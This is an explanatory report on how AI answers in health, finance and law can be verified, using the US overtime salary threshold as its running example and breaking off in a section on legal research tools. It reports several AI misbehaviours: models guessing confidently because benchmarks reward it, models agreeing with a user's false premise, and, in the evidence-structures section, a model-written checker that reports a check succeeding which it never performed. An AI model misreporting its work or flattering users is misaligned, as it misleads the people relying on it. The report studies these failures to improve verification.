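# Verifying AI-generated answers in high-stakes regulated domains

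## How assistants answer, and what regulated fields demand

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and people now ask them about drug doses, tax deductions, loan terms and employment law. A wrong answer in these fields can injure someone or put an employer in breach of a rule. Verification means testing each statement in an answer before anyone relies on it. Developers of general-purpose assistants have made them much more accurate by letting models search for documents, cite them and reason at length before answering, but an answer produced this way can still be untested. Domain-bounded verification is a stricter approach in which a checker compares each statement with a fixed and dated set of authorities for one field, and certifies nothing outside that set. The reasons for wanting it lie in how a language model produces text and what a regulated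 field requires of an answer.

### How a language model writes

The language model at the core of an assistant is a program that works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) accordingly defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

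Suppose someone asks for the minimum salary a US employer must pay a manager to avoid owing overtime, and the model has so far written "The federal threshold is $". Recent web pages give both $684 and $844 a week. The model might assign 684 a probability of 70% and 844 a probability of 25%. Whichever number the software draws, the sentence will be grammatical and sound equally confident. No step in this process looks up the regulation unless the developer has added retrieval, which gives the model documents to use as it writes.

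The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model of any size can't predict it. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with feedback and scored tasks, partly to make it more truthful.

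### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to both stages of training.

Their argument about pretraining turns writing into a simpler task, that of sorting valid statements from errors. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and some erroneous (E). Mix valid statements from the training text with an equal share of random errors, and use the model itself as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Call the share it sorts wrongly err_iiv, for "is it valid". The share of errors in what the model writes, err, then obeys

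err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, that is, how far the probability it gives to statements above the threshold departs from their real frequency. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the sorter can do little better than toss a coin, so err_iiv is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny. The bound then puts the error rate for such birthdays close to 1.

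A corollary of the theorem is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Regulated fields have many facts like that, such as a county's fee schedule or a deadline in a notice that nobody quoted. The overtime threshold is different because many pages repeat it, but old and new pages give different figures. The theorem assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect worse results without that assumption.

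The theorem, however, covers only pretrained models built to model language broadly. A system that answered from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for the failure of post-training to teach models to say "I don't know" more often. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing never scores worse. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the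 model is more than 90% likely to be right.

This is an argument from incentives. It rests on proofs and a survey of benchmarks, with no experiment in which someone retrained a model under different scoring. But the incentive is easy to see in figures that OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
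| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Chatbots also rarely declined medical questions in the same period. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit in which five chatbots refused 2 of 250 questions in February 2025, while expert raters judged about half of the responses problematic. The auditors had designed the questions to mislead the chatbots, so the audit overstates how often an ordinary user would have received a problematic response.

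Models have improved a great deal since then. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. In November 2025 the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The model answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or partly answers the remaining 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Developers now seem able to reduce such guessing, but they have done so unevenly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, wrong answers make up only 4% of the cases in which it fails to answer correctly.

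Professional work also requires more than recall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that models score between 60 and 90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Newer models have probably exceeded some of those scores. But someone with a single question can't tell from a success rate over many questions whether the answer they received is correct.

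### What a regulated field demands

Health, finance and law are often listed as high-stakes fields because mistakes in them can harm people. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for these three fields, gives incorrect diagnoses and unsafe treatments as medical examples. A field counts as regulated here when binding rules determine the correct answer. For example, a legislature and an agency set the rules for overtime pay, and an employer who follows a different rule still owes the wages, even if that rule is better reasoned.

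The sources of such rules differ in legal authority. In US law, a statute outranks the regulations an agency issues under it, and a court can strike down a regulation that goes beyond the statute. An agency's web guidance ranks lower, and a law firm's newsletter has no binding force, even if it is accurate. Pretraining does not account for this ranking, because the model learns to predict the text of regulations and newsletters alike, and the newsletters may well outnumber the regulation in the training data.

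Rules also vary by date and place. A tax rate applies to a particular tax year, and a medical licence applies to the state that issued it. Szelestey and colleagues observe that in law, jurisdiction strongly affects whether a document's content is true, which makes hallucinations hard to detect in a model working alone. For example, the sentence "The threshold is $35,568" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the country, state and date.

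Physicians are responsible for the prescriptions they sign and lawyers for the filings they sign, and courts have sanctioned lawyers whose filings cited invented cases. In employment law, the employer is liable. The California Department of Industrial Relations warns in *California's minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour* (2025) that employers who violate the state's minimum wage laws may owe back wages, penalties and liquidated damages (a further sum owed to the worker). Getting the wrong figure from a chatbot does not reduce what the employer owes.

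### The running example: a $40,000 salary

Is an employee on a $40,000 salary exempt from US overtime pay? Answering this takes more than comparing two numbers, and the question is complex enough to test every method discussed below.

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal statute on wages and hours, requires employers to pay at least one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. It exempts employees who work in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity". The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the statute does not mention a salary. The salary requirement comes from Department of Labor regulations, under which an exempt employee must generally meet three tests. Under the duties test, the employee's main duties must be executive, administrative or professional, as the regulations define those terms. Under the salary basis test, the employer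 must pay a fixed salary that does not shrink with the quality or quantity of the work. Under the salary level test, the salary must reach a minimum amount.

The Department recounts the recent history of that minimum in the Federal Register's *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions for Executive, Administrative, Professional, Outside Sales* (2026). A 2019 rule set it at $684 a week, or $35,568 a year. In April 2024 the Department issued a rule that raised it to $844 a week from 1 July 2024, which Law and the Workplace's *Texas Court Strikes Down Federal Overtime Rule Again* (2024) puts at $43,888 a year. The same rule was due to raise it to $1,128 a week in January 2025. On 15 November 2024 a federal court in Texas annulled the rule, ruling that the Department had exceeded its authority. A second Texas court did the same in December. The appeals court dismissed both appeals in May 2026.

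The Code of Federal Regulations, the government's compilation of its rules, still contained the annulled rule for eighteen months after the first judgment. The Department replaced the text on 15 May 2026 and conceded in the notice that delay could "mislead employees and employers who consult the CFR". The US Department of Labor (2026) announced the change as a restoration of the $684 level, which it had been enforcing all along. An assistant could therefore have copied the figure accurately from the official code and still been wrong.

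Where a state sets a higher level, the state's figure applies, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes. California requires twice the state minimum wage for full-time work, which comes to $70,304 in 2026. The figure will rise to $72,384 on 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California's minimum wage set to increase to $17.40 per hour* (2026).

| Rule | Minimum salary per year | Status in December 2026 | Does $40,000 reach it? |
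|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, 2019 rule | $35,568 | In force | Yes |
| Federal, 2024 rule, first step | $43,888 | Vacated November 2024 | No |
| Federal, 2024 rule, second step | $58,656 | Vacated before its start date | No |
| California, 2026 | $70,304 | In force | No |
| California, 2027 | $72,384 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No |

The correct answer in December 2026 therefore depends on the state and the job. Where no higher state threshold applies, $40,000 (about $769 a week) meets the federal salary level, and the employee is exempt if the pay is a true salary and the duties qualify. In California, the salary is too low. The salary tests do not apply to doctors, lawyers, teachers or outside sales employees, and several US territories have lower federal minimums.

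### Kinds of error

An answer to this question consists of several claims, which are statements that can each be true or false on their own. The answer can go wrong in at least six ways, some much easier for a reader to notice than others.

In the best-known error, the assistant supports its answer with a court decision or a Labor Department letter that does not exist. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports nearly 1,000 documented cases in which lawyers or self-represented litigants submitted such invented sources to courts. The newest models almost never make up references, according to a Stanford study described by Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). Invented sources were also the easiest error to catch, since anyone who looks for the source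 fails to find it.

That search will not expose a misgrounded claim, which cites a real source that does not support it. For example, an assistant might state that the threshold is $43,888 and cite the Texas judgment of November 2024. The case is real, concerns the right rule and discusses that figure, but a user would have to read the judgment to learn that it annulled the figure.

An assistant can also state an outdated rule with a correct citation, such as the $43,888 threshold with a citation to the 2024 rule. LLRX describes an example from a law school exam, in which OpenAI's model o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, after the model's training data ended in May. The user can also introduce the outdated rule, by asking "Now that the threshold is $43,888, must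 I pay overtime?" A model that tends to agree with users may build on the premise instead of correcting it. When Szelestey and colleagues planted confident falsehoods in their questions, the best model they tested caught 94.7% of them, excluding meaningless responses. But the Stanford study found that models' tendency to agree with users has grown.

An answer that cites $35,568 to an employer in Los Angeles uses a figure from the wrong jurisdiction. The figure is correct, current and official, but it does not decide the case. LLRX reports that researchers who tested 2024 models on the same legal scenarios in different locations found hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These rates are surely out of date, but the gap between places may last longer if it exists because less has been written about some of them.

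An assistant may also quote every relevant provision word for word and still misapply the rule to the facts. Suppose the $40,000 consists of a $30,000 salary and $10,000 in commissions. Commissions and bonuses may supply only a tenth of the required $684 a week, or $68.40. The salary comes to about $577 a week, and adding the permitted $68.40 brings it to about $645, so the employee fails the test even though the $40,000 total exceeds $35,568.

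Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. For example, an assistant might answer, "The federal threshold is $35,568. A salary of $40,000 exceeds it." Both claims are true, and a reader can confirm them on an official page in a minute. The answer contains no hallucination by the definition above, but it leaves out that an employee's duties must also qualify for the overtime exemption. An employer who acts on it and stops paying overtime to a receptionist whose duties do not qualify has broken the law.

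## What it means for an answer to be verified

An employer who looked up both claims in the receptionist answer would have found them true and could reasonably have called the answer verified, yet still have broken the law by relying on it. The word "verified" therefore means little without details of the check. This report counts an answer as verified when the listed claims passed and a record states six things: which claims were checked, against what standard, who or what checked them, by what test, how often that test errs, and the date of the check.

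Engineers and auditors use "verification" in much the same way. Electropedia's *verification*, an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines the term as confirmation by objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. The evidence can come from an inspection, a document review or a second calculation. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2019), has a standard for professional bodies that verify claims, such as companies' statements about their greenhouse gas emissions. Under its text, which Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Conformity assessment* (2022) reproduces as a draft national standard, a claim should be clearly identifiable and open to consistent evaluation. The checker may be the organisation that made the claim, a body that will use it, or an outsider with neither role. ISO uses levels of assurance,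 such as "reasonable" or "limited", instead of an error rate. For AI, a developer can measure an error rate by running a software checker on thousands of test answers, and that rate gives the user much more information than a level of assurance.

For the $40,000 question, a record might look like this:

| Detail | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | The federal minimum is $684 a week; $40,000 a year is about $769 a week; $769 meets the minimum |
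| Standard | Federal overtime regulations as republished on 15 May 2026 |
| Checker | A payroll specialist who did not write the answer |
| Test | Read the passage that sets the minimum; redo the division and the comparison |
| Error rate | In a trial, the specialist passed 6 of 50 wrong answers and rejected 4 of 150 right ones |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |

This record verifies only a comparison of salaries, not the claim that "the employee is exempt", because nobody examined the duties, the salary basis or state law. A single label on the whole answer would hide that gap. The date of the check matters as much as the list of claims. A careful checker would have accepted $844 and rejected $684 in September 2024, but should have done the opposite in December. A checker who relied on the Code of Federal Regulations in December would have made the wrong decision.

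A verified answer can still be wrong, because every checker makes mistakes. A false pass is a wrong answer or claim that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects.

### Neighbours of a verified answer

The model in the earlier example gave $684 a probability of 70%, so over ten runs it would output the correct threshold about seven times. Those seven answers are true, but no one has checked them any more than the other three, which are worded just as confidently. Even if the output included a reliable confidence estimate of 70%, that figure would describe how often the model is right on questions of this kind, and someone would still have to look up the threshold to verify the answer.

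An answer is grounded when its claims follow from documents that the model had before it. Law and the Workplace's *DOL makes it official 2024 overtime rule is gone* (2026) recounts the increases that the annulled rule would have made, giving $684, $844 and $1,128 in a single sentence. An assistant that read this post and reported $1,128 as the current minimum would have misread its source. But the same figure copied from the 2024 rule would be grounded and wrong. The same error is possible with highly compensated employees, who face a separate test based on total annual pay. The US Department of Labor lists $107,432 as the threshold in force, while the 2024 rule contains $132,964 and $151,164.

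A citation shows where the support for an answer is supposed to be, which makes the answer easier to verify. Many readers will not look past the citation, but a link to the 2024 rule doesn't show whether anyone has opened it.

Validation of a whole system is harder to tell apart from verification, because it involves real testing. ISO separates the two by time. Validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 overtime questions and it gets 950 right. This is good evidence that the assistant suits questions like those. But if 40 of the questions involved commissions and the assistant got 30 of them wrong, it was right only 25% of the time on commissions and 98% of the time on everything else. An employer asking about an employee with a $30,000 salary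 and $10,000 in commissions couldn't tell from the overall score of 95% that the assistant did much worse on questions of that kind.

### How many wrong answers pass

A checker's error rates have to cover both the wrong answers it passes and the correct answers it rejects. How far a user can trust an answer that passed also depends on what share of the answers were wrong before checking.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones, so it rejects 120 wrong answers and 85 right ones. Users receive the other 795 answers, of which 765 are right and 30, or 3.8%, are wrong. The table adds two weaker checkers that also reject 10% of the right answers.

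| Share of wrong answers caught | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 765 | 3.8% |
| 60% | 60 | 765 | 7.3% |
| 40% | 90 | 765 | 10.5% |

In general, if a share w of all answers is wrong, and the checker catches a share c of the wrong answers and rejects a share a of the right ones, then

share of passed answers that are wrong = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

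If 5% of the original answers were wrong, 1.2% of the answers that the best of the three checkers passed would be wrong, and this would rise to 8.7% if 30% of the originals were wrong. So a vendor who measured this error rate on easy questions can't assume it will hold for hard ones, even if the checker is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both sets.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In this example, the gain is 11 percentage points for the best checker and between 4 and 5 for the worst. A checker that rejected right and wrong answers at the same rate would have no gain, however many it rejected.

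The best checker also rejects correct answers. Of the 205 answers it rejects, 85 (41%) are correct. If a person reviews every rejection, more than a third of that work goes into clearing correct answers. If nobody reviews them, users lose one in ten of the correct answers.

The figures so far count whole answers, but a checker usually works on individual claims. Suppose an answer has twelve claims, each 97% likely to be right and independent of the others. The probability that all twelve are right is 0.97¹², or 69%. Errors often occur together in one answer, as when a single wrong figure makes three later steps wrong, and then more answers contain no errors. Without the assumption of independence, the probability that all twelve claims are right could be anywhere from 64% to 97%. If the claims are independent, each would have to be 99.6% likely to be right for 95% of twelve-claim answers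 to be free of error.

False alarms multiply in the same way. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct claims will accept all twelve claims in a fully correct answer only 28% of the time. This gives developers a strong reason to loosen the checker, which lets more wrong claims through. A figure such as "97% accurate" is therefore of little use until the vendor says whether it refers to individual claims or whole answers.

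### Errors that writer and checker share

One likely reason a checker would catch only 40% of wrong answers is that it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Developers often use a model as judge, a language model that checks another model's answer. If both models learned the wrong figure of $43,888 from the many web pages from 2024, the second will approve the first one's error, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

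*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate, or shared a developer or base architecture. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike, so a second model is less useful for finding them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is zero if the mistakes are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

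FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while halving one model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9%.

Those two correlations come from experiments on 15 open-weight models by Gorbett and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Mistakes correlated at 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no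 outputs instead, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted on three datasets were false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, the share was under 3%. The high figures should be discounted somewhat, because half of the claims in these tests were false by design, far more than in a good assistant's answers, and the models had to reply at once without reasoning.

Lu and colleagues had 37 models solve problems and check solutions, with reasoning allowed, and found that checking works best when the solver and checker come from different families. Models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their relatives, and the closer two models' solutions were in content, the more wrong ones the checker accepted. The apparent disagreement with Gorbett and colleagues may come from what was checked. Lu's checkers graded text that a model had written, while Gorbett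 and colleagues used fixed claims that none of the models had written. A checker from another family probably removes much of the bias towards reasoning that resembles its own, but does little about factual errors that both families learned from the same web. For the overtime threshold, these shared errors are the more serious problem. Giving the checker the current regulation to read should help more than switching to another family, since the regulation contains information that neither model may have learned.

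A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example "$40,000 reaches the federal minimum" and "$40,000 does not reach the federal minimum". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In their illustration, two models wrongly accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs and accept both statements in 6 of those. The test proves a shared error rate of at least 6% but misses the other four cases, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on the right answer. A low detected error rate is therefore weak evidence of a good checker, since two models that consistently applied the same outdated threshold would pass the test perfectly.

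### What products mean by "verified"

Vaquill, an AI research tool for lawyers, attaches one of three labels to each response. It automatically checks that quotations appear word for word in the source, citations lead to real authorities, paraphrases are supported by the passage, and inferences hold up against the cited material. A response is "Verified" if sources fully support every material claim, "Partially Verified" if most claims pass but some have weak support, and "Unverified" if one or more material claims fail.

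Now consider an answer that gives the minimum as $844 a week and cites the 2024 rule. The quotation is exact, the rule is real, and the passage supports the claim, so the answer should earn the top label. Vaquill is open about this. It warns that a badge does not certify a source as "current, controlling, or applicable to your facts", and sends users to separate tools to find out whether a case is still good law or a statute has changed. (The VALID result of Amazon's logic checks has a similar limit, since it depends on rules that someone has already encoded.)

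Vaquill also says that it flags or removes failed claims before the user sees the response. Removal could do harm in a case like the receptionist's. If the assistant wrote that the duties must also qualify, but had retrieved no passage on duties, the checker might delete the answer's most important sentence and label the rest "Verified". Of the six details, Vaquill's documentation covers the claims, the standard and the test fairly well. It describes the checker only as automatic and gives no error rate.

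Pearl, a company that connects customers with human experts, uses "verified" in two ways. Pearl's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2025) promotes "verified AI", in which a qualified expert can check any response if the user asks. The company had counted more than 55,000 queries and more than 7,000 expert verifications at the time, which suggests that experts checked roughly one query in eight. Pearl also offers healthcare businesses a mode called "Pearl AI verified", in which a human expert reviews and corrects every response before the customer sees it. The word describes the answer a customer sees only in this second mode, since the first offers a check that most customers apparently did not use.

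Pearl also advertises a "67% accuracy rate in professional domains compared to ChatGPT". This could mean that 67% of answers were right, that Pearl did better than ChatGPT on 67% of questions, or something else. The company doesn't name a test set or a standard of correctness, so readers can't tell which meaning is intended.

Thomson Reuters (2026) calls its standard for AI used in work under professional duties of care "fiduciary-grade." The standard requires every material output to lead back to a source that a qualified professional can find, cite and verify. The company leaves the verifying, and all accountability, to that professional. An answer that meets the standard is verifiable, which is useful, but the customer still has to verify it.

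### The Pieces settlement

An advertised error rate can itself need checking. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that drafts clinical summaries in patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it and that the company had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are the same number.

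The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The two sides settled in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. The company also pointed out that the settlement was not financial. Nobody proved in court that the figures were false, so the case is better evidence of what a regulator may challenge than of how often the product erred.

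A rate as low as one in 100,000 would take a lot of work to support. If the rate counts summaries, it would allow up to 54 critical hallucinations among 5.4 million. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that level, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no critical hallucinations. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours. A company could save time by using a model as judge, but any hallucinations the judge missed would lower the measured rate. If the judge missed half of them, the company would unknowingly report half the true rate. An advertised hallucination rate therefore needs to come with the checker's error rate and definitions of "critical" and "severe".

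### Answers that carry their own evidence

Some answers come with material that lets a sceptic check them without trusting the system that wrote them. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose making this a general requirement. In their framework, TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), an AI system responds to a question with an answer and an evidence structure, which is whatever a checker in that field would need to test the answer. The evidence must be independently checkable and substantially easier to check than to produce. Its form depends on the field and the user, and the system can strengthen it over several rounds as the user raises objections.

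Suppose an AI system says that 474,397,531 is prime, and a sceptical user wants proof. The system supplies a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 and a "witness" number a. The user checks that a raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that a raised to (N − 1)/p does not for any prime factor p. For example, if N = 7, the factors of 6 are 2 and 3, and the witness 3 works because 3⁶ leaves remainder 1 while 3³ leaves 6 and 3² leaves 2. These checks can all succeed only if N is prime. Finding a certificate for a large number can take a great deal of computing, but checking one is routine arithmetic. Finally, the system writes the whole argument in a form that the proof checker Lean can test.

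Law has no such endpoint. In their second example, Bowers and Ludäscher ask whether a disability rights tester may sue a hotel over its website if she never meant to stay there. The system reads four briefs, totaling 164 pages, and produces a map of 40 arguments, 21 for the tester's right to sue and 19 against, with 52 attacks and 40 supporting links between them. A user can compare each argument with the brief it came from, and software can work out which positions survive the attacks on them. This can show at most that a position is defensible.

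The example also shows that a program can report a successful check it never made. The system wrote a short program to check the map, including whether the arguments respect the order in which the parties filed their briefs. The program prints that this check succeeded, but it never compares any dates. Its list of the filing order is also wrong, because it puts the outside organisations' brief ahead of the tester's, which was filed a week earlier. Bowers and Ludäscher invite curious readers to inspect the code and judge whether they can trust it, but most users of a payroll assistant would accept the reported result without looking at the code.

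The $40,000 question would need several kinds of evidence. The division and comparison are as easy to check as the powers of 3. Checking the $684 figure requires the dated text of the regulation and any court judgments on it. Deciding whether a particular manager's duties qualify requires facts about the job and arguments on both sides. When evidence falls short, TAIR has a model look for standard objections that the evidence fails to answer. "Has a court annulled this rule?" would be a good objection to include.

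Easily checked evidence is harder to produce in regulated domains than in mathematics. Lu and colleagues found that checking helps most on mathematical and logical problems, and less on factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the writer. Supplying the regulation narrows this gap for the claims in an answer, but no comparable document shows that the answer has left nothing out. TAIR also uses a model to score the evidence before the user sees it, so errors which that model shares with the one that wrote the answer can go undetected unless an outside tool or an expert does the final check. Bowers and Ludäscher present the framework as a vision and have yet to measure how many wrong answers it would let through.

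## Retrieval

Developers use retrieval to give a model relevant documents, such as the current overtime regulation, so that it doesn't have to rely on whatever it learned from old web pages. Vendors have promised a lot for this method. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote a Thomson Reuters executive who said in 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero". When they tested the tool, a third of its responses contained a hallucination.

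### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document in a collection into passages, often a few hundred words long. A separate neural network, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector q. The software compares q with the vector d of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

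similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Suppose vectors had only three numbers and a question about the minimum salary for exempt employees was represented as (2, 1, 0). A passage on salary levels at (4, 2, 1) would score 0.98, and a passage on child labour at (1, 0, 3) would score 0.28. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results, since keyword search works better for exact strings such as a section number.

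The software ranks the passages by score and keeps perhaps a few dozen. A re-ranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together, then scores them again. It can pick up details that separate vectors miss, but it is too slow to run on a whole library. The software then puts the best few passages into the model's input along with the question. For example, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the top five passages for one set of questions and capped the text at 6,000 tokens.

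The model then writes as it always does, one token at a time. Having "$684 per week" in its input might raise the probability that it writes 684 from 70% to 99%. That is a large improvement, but no step compares the finished sentence with the retrieved passage.

Newer assistants work as agents that search repeatedly. The model writes a query, receives the results, and then determines whether to search again or answer. For the $40,000 question, it might search first for the federal threshold, then for state rules, then for court rulings.

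General assistants usually search the open web instead of a fixed library. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model typically decides whether a question calls for a search. LLRX describes July 2025 tests in which ChatGPT had web search on by default, but warns that a tool able to search may not do so for every question. If two people ask about the overtime threshold, one may therefore get an answer based on a current web page and the other an answer based on training data.

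### What retrieval improves

Retrieval lets a model use law made after it was trained. o3 could have found with a single search that the Supreme Court had overruled the *Chevron* doctrine. Retrieval also helps with rare facts, such as a county's fee schedule, because the model can find them even if a searchable collection contains only one copy.

Good sources can also help a tool correct a user's mistake. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, whether a six-year time limit applied to certain retaliation claims under the False Claims Act. The question was based on an old Supreme Court case, and Congress had since amended the statute. The tool's answer explained the mistake and cited the updated section.

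*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, gives some evidence that retrieval reduces made-up content in people's work. Law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) or no AI. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students from two universities worked on six assignments. The hallucination count for students without AI comes from *Ready for Primetime*, in which vLex, the maker of Vincent, quotes the paper.

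| Result | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, where significant | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, in five of six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The difference between three and four hallucinations is too small to be meaningful, but three versus eleven is more suggestive. If both tools were equally prone to hallucination and the errors were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Vincent differed from o1-preview in other ways, such as supplying ready-made prompts, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

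The trial gives much weaker support for the idea that retrieval makes legal work more accurate. Most of the gains in quality were in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, with one clear improvement, when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document that they had already received. The students could also correct a tool's output before submitting it, whereas an employer may act directly on what a chatbot writes. (The companies provided free access to their tools but no funding. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from the company that now sells Vincent, gives the number of students in the published version as 137.)

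### The argument that a retrieved answer is verified

Someone who treats an answer as verified because it came from retrieved documents is relying on an argument like this:

1. The search found the right document.
2. The document is authoritative, and in force for the place and date in question.
3. The retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question.
4. The answer follows from those passages.
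5. Therefore, the answer is verified.

The answer is correct if the four premises are true, but it is verified only if someone has checked them, which ordinary retrieval software doesn't do. A high similarity score is some evidence that the document is on the right subject, but almost no evidence for the rest. Uncertainty also compounds across the premises, as it does across the claims in an answer. If each premise were 95% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 81% of the time.

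Suppose an employer asked in March 2026 whether a manager on $40,000 a year was exempt from overtime pay, and the assistant retrieved the salary section of the Code of Federal Regulations. This was the right section of an official source, but it still contained the annulled 2024 rule, which set a minimum salary of $1,128 a week. The assistant would conclude that the manager, on about $769 a week, was not exempt, and its only error would be to treat the 2024 rule as still in force.

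The annulled text looks like better evidence than the current text. Under its figure, the manager fails the salary level test, which settles the question without any information about duties. Under the correct figure of $684, the manager passes that test, and someone must still examine the duties and the salary basis. An agent that stops searching once it has enough for a complete answer would therefore stop after finding the annulled text but continue after finding the current text.

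### Error rates in legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested how far retrieval had solved the problem in tools made for lawyers. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. In spring 2024 they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, and GPT-4 without retrieval.

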